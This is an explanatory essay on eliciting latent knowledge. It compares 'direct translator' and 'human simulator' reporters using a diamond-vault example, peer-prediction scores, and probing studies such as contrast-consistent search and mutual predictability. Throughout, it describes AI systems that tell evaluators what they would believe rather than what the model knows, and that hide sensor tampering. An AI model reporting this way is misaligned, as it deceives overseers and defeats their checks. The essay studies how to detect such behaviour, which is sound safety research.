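Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's equipment, and the owner watches the room through a camera. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then looks for action sequences whose predicted video would look good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still show a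 diamond on its pedestal.

To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account. The owner therefore adds a *reporter*, a second part that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People label the right answers in simple cases, where they can tell what happened, and the owner trains the reporter on these labels. The owner hopes the reporter will also answer correctly in the complicated cases.

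Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

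| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | What would a viewer think? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows an old recording | No | Yes | Yes |

The reliable labels come from cases like those in the first two rows, where the reporters agree. If a case like the third gets into the training data and fools the people who label it, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistake.

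*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves two theorems based on these observations. If evaluators make mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every model that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions gives the answers the evaluators would believe. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such a model. The second theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. It covers training methods that don't favor any model over others that perform equally well, so it might not cover a method that uses the model's internals or happens to favor honest models. Both theorems also assume that the model and the evaluators describe the world with the same variables, which makes honesty easier to define than it may be in practice.

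### One model, two questions

A developer could borrow the two questions of the Bayesian truth serum and ask one model both "What is true?" and "What would most people say?"

Suppose a model says that Philadelphia is not the capital of Pennsylvania and predicts that 70% of people would say it is. The developer can check the prediction with a survey, so they can use an ordinary proper scoring rule to train the model to make such predictions honestly. The difference between the two answers also shows that the model's answer about the capital isn't just a copy of what it expects most people to say.

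A gap between the two answers doesn't show that the first is what the model knows. A human simulator has learned to predict what the people who labeled its training data would say, and they could look up the capital. It would answer "no" to the first question because the labelers would, and "70%" to the second because it predicts the public's answers. The gap would then reflect a difference between the labelers and the public.

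The serum's formula can't fix this. When the model is the only respondent, whichever answer it gives has a share of 100%. The information score would be ln(1/0.30) = 1.20 for "no" and ln(1/0.70) = 0.36 for "yes", so the model would score higher by giving the answer it expects fewer people to give. The developer could use the shares from a survey of people instead, but a model that predicted the survey perfectly would then score ln 1 = 0 for either answer.

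The Bayesian truth serum works only if a respondent's own opinion changes how she expects others to answer. A language model has read so much about what people think that its own answer does little to change its prediction of theirs, and asking it a hundred times adds no new information.

The serum also assumes that respondents care about their scores. A model that is only answering questions gains nothing from a high score. Training on the score would reinforce whatever scores best, which may be a more accurate simulation of people. Developers can still use the serum's second question, which asks how other people would answer. The model's reply directly estimates the human belief that it might be repeating in its first answer.

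### Why a panel doesn't settle it

A panel of models provides more respondents, but each model can easily predict what people would say. The models could therefore match one another's answers by reporting that prediction instead of what they know.

Suppose the right answer is "yes" for half of a set of questions, and people believe the right answer 60% of the time, whether that is "yes" or "no". Each honest model is right 80% of the time, and honest models' errors are independent of one another's and of people's. Each human simulator correctly predicts what people believe 95% of the time, also with independent errors. The score is the simple multi-task one, which is the rate of agreement on the same question minus the rate of agreement on different questions (50% here).

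| Panel | Right answers | Agreement on the same question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest models | 80% | 68% | 0.18 |
| Human simulators | 59% | 90.5% | 0.405 |

The simulators earn more than twice as much with far worse answers. An honest panel that was right 95% of the time would also earn 0.405, so the designer couldn't distinguish the two panels by score, even with perfect measurement.

A single honest model among simulators would score 0.054, and so would a single simulator among honest models. No model in either panel would gain by switching alone, so the result depends on where the panel starts. Models trained on human labels may well start as simulators, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models predicted one another's answers better than they judged the truth. Qiu and colleagues' score can also reward shared human beliefs, unless the expert model can already predict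 them. Output agreement has the same weakness, since it elicits common knowledge.

### Looking for truth inside a model

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a model treats as true without using labels or the model's own answers. They turned each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". They ran both through the model and recorded its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. After removing the average difference between "Yes" texts and "No" texts, they fitted a *probe*, a simple formula that converts activations into a probability that the text is true.

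If the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of *p* and the "No" text a probability of *q*, its loss is:

(*p* − (1 − *q*))² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when the probe is confident. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Burns and colleagues train the probe to minimize the average loss, a method they call *contrast-consistent search*.

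The probes were right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. The models' direct answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for any bias toward one answer, and probes fitted with correct labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of direct answers from one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its probe's accuracy stayed above 82%.

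The probe therefore found information that the model's answers didn't reflect. But Burns and colleagues saw similar behavior when the earlier questions had correct answers, so the long prompt may have confused the model. They also used questions that people can answer, such as whether a movie review is positive. On these questions, a probe for truth and a probe for what a person would say give nearly the same results.

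Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss used in contrast-consistent search can't distinguish a probe for what a model knows from a probe for what it predicts people believe. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether most people would answer yes. If it gives the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text a probability of 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, its loss is zero. Even a probe that follows a coin tossed in advance for each question has zero loss. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a probe, since that depends on which features are most prominent in the activations.

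To see what training does find, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, many of the probes learned to detect the extra word and did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. In another test, the prompt said that Alice, an expert whom everybody copies, thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random, and the probes predicted that opinion.

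In a subtler version, the prompt showed how Alice had classified other texts, but not her opinion of the text in question. She classified texts correctly unless they were about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave Alice's answer. Two other methods that don't use labels mostly gave the correct answer.

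These experiments don't prove that the probes detected a belief. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the test with Alice's stated opinion, a probe could succeed by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. Their stronger, more general argument is that any sensible person's beliefs are roughly consistent, so a model's simulation of that person would still pass stricter tests of logical consistency.

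Burns has suggested that a model may represent only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and work out which one is the model's own belief. Farquhar and colleagues expect many more, because predicting internet text requires representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Researchers could narrow the list using questions too hard for people. A feature for human belief should indicate uncertainty on these questions, while a feature for the model's knowledge might not. But this test could fail because people are often confident and wrong, as when they say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

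### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels instead of a probe. They start with a *pretrained* model, which has learned only to predict text, and a list of claims to mark true or false. They score a set of labels by how well the model can predict each label from all the others:

the sum over all claims *i* of log P(label *i* | claim *i*, all the other labeled claims)

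They multiply this *mutual predictability* by a constant and subtract a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or changes labels one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it. The researchers then train the model on the labels the search has found. The method resembles peer prediction with labels in place of respondents, except that one model makes all the predictions.

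| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Mutually predictable labels | Training on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | Not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The reference labels were single human judgments for the third task and the correct answers for the others. The researchers also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it did as well as one trained with human labels, scoring better on chat and safety and worse on math and code.

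The blog post result is the best evidence that such a method can go beyond human judgment. Five people who tried the task were right only about 60% of the time, so a model that simulated their answers could not have reached 80%. The TruthfulQA result is encouraging but weaker evidence. Its questions concern common misconceptions, which the labels mostly avoided, but careful people know the answers and have written about them, so a model that simulated a good fact-checker would do just as well.

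The method did no better than chance on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to defeat it, in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. It can only find concepts that the model already associates with the task, and the model doesn't associate the sun with good poems. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search for the better response almost always gave every claim the same label, the equivalent of raters who all say "h".

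Labels that record what most people believe can also be mutually predictable and free of contradictions. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes methods that select labels for these properties as searching for the set of answers to which the pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability. It argues that a pretrained model is the best available guide because it has learned from the largest sample of data. But most of that sample is human writing, so the model could also assign a high probability to a popular mistake.

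In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when another feature is more prominent than truth. They name human beliefs as one such feature, though their experiments use others. For math problems, they added a sentence to the prompt saying that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points, while extra punctuation changed it by less than five. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods' answers matched the political leaning of the statements better than the statements' factual accuracy.

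Canavan and colleagues tested a related method in place of Wen's search. It needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. Combining label-free methods with training on easy labeled questions only sometimes helped. The methods also produced about as much confidence on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on math problems. A developer might see none of these failures on questions that nobody can check.

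### Experiments that separate two sets of beliefs

Researchers can make a model represent beliefs other than its own by having it play somebody else. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past. When playing Darwin, for example, the model should accept that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. The researchers fitted probes to simple true and false statements, then scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

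Training the model on 300 answers in character made it play the part convincingly, but raised the probe's score for the period's false beliefs by only 0.05. When the researchers wrote one of these beliefs as the model's own answer and then asked whether it was sure, it defended the belief 14% of the time. More intensive character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended the beliefs 62% of the time. For comparison, training that made a model broadly misaligned raised its scores for falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities by 0.28.

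This suggests that a model can say what somebody else believes while keeping its own view of the facts. But the separation isn't complete. After the ordinary role-play training, the period's false beliefs scored 0.43, which implies about 0.38 before it, well above the average falsehood. The probe may respond partly to how widely people have held a claim, or these claims may just be harder to judge than the simple statements used to set the scale. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may detect something merely related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

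Role-play is also easier to detect than the human simulator, because an instruction to be Darwin specifies whose beliefs the model should express, whereas a human simulator would give human beliefs as its ordinary answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie, and drops questions on which this answer is wrong. This is a reasonable way to test whether a probe can detect the model's own belief while it plays a role. But under this definition, any answer a human simulator consistently gave would count as its belief, and the experiment would leave out every question on which human beliefs had led it to a wrong answer.

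Other experiments compare a model's answers with its activations. On TruthfulQA, Gorbett and colleagues looked at the half of the claims that each model was most confident about. The models got 39% of these wrong. In random pairs of one true and one false claim, they measured how often the true claim scored higher. This figure was typically 18 or 30 percentage points higher for the probe than for the model's own confidence, depending on the type of probe. So models contain information that could correct some of their answers to questions about misconceptions. But both types of probe need labeled examples, so nobody can fit them directly to questions that people can't answer.

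*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that such probes may detect what a model believes instead of what is true. Probe readings on models' own answers could differ from the facts, but they helped to predict whether a model would take an answer back. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's underlying belief about an event from many different responses. For the best models, the probability a model gave when asked once had over 90% of the predictive power of that inferred belief.

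Both results make it more plausible that a capable model has a stable internal estimate and can report it, but they don't show what the estimate is about. A human simulator could also base all its responses on a stable estimate of what people would conclude, and report that estimate accurately when asked.

A more direct experiment would use facts that the model has good evidence for and that its labelers would get wrong. The researchers would ask the model for the truth and for the labelers' likely answer, and look for both in its activations. None of the experiments above does all of this.

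### What the second question can do

The most hopeful argument for asking about human belief is that the developer can then remove its influence on the scores. In the panel example, if a survey has found what people believe about each question, the developer can compare answers only between questions on which people give the same answer, just as comparing cameras of the same brand removed the reward for reporting the brand. Among these questions, the simulators agree as often on different questions as on the same one, so their score falls from 0.405 to zero, while the honest models still score 0.17.

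Without a survey, the designer has to rely on a model's predictions of human belief. If these are right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the panel's, the simulators still earn 0.077, and they would earn more if the predictions were worse. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), 41 openly available models were less sensitive than people to whether a character in a story knew that an object had moved. Stronger models may do better, but the developer should check their predictions against real people.

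It is better to keep answers that match the predicted human belief, but not count them as evidence that the model knows more than people do. Discarding them would remove every answer from a model that only copies its prediction, but it would also remove 56% of the honest models' answers, most of which are correct because people are often right. The remaining answers are right 73% of the time, compared with 80% before.

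A harder problem is that "people" can mean many groups. If the developer asks what the public believes, a model that simulates experts will pass. If the developer asks what experts believe, the model may still be simulating the particular people who labeled its answers. The developer can ask about each of these groups but can't list every possible evaluator. The comparison is also safer as a test than as a training target. Rewarding the model for disagreeing with people would be a mistake, because it could earn the reward by rejecting popular beliefs that are true.

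The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a related proposal that uses pairs of situations in which the camera shows exactly the same thing, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, while a direct translator can give different ones, so the developer could reward reporters whose answers change. The developer could also ask what a viewer would think and check that the answer stays the same, as it should. A change alone doesn't show that a reporter is truthful, however, because the answers would also change if it said "stolen" when the diamond was safe and "safe" when it was stolen.

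To find out whether the answers change in the right direction, the developer needs some cases where the truth is known but the usual evaluators can't see it. The owner of the vault could secretly remove the diamond, play an old recording through the camera, and ask the reporter both questions. If its answer to the first is that the diamond is there, the reporter has failed, provided the predictor had enough information to detect the switch. If its answers are that the diamond is gone and that a viewer would think it's still there, the reporter isn't simulating the viewer, but it could still be simulating the owner, who knows about the recording.
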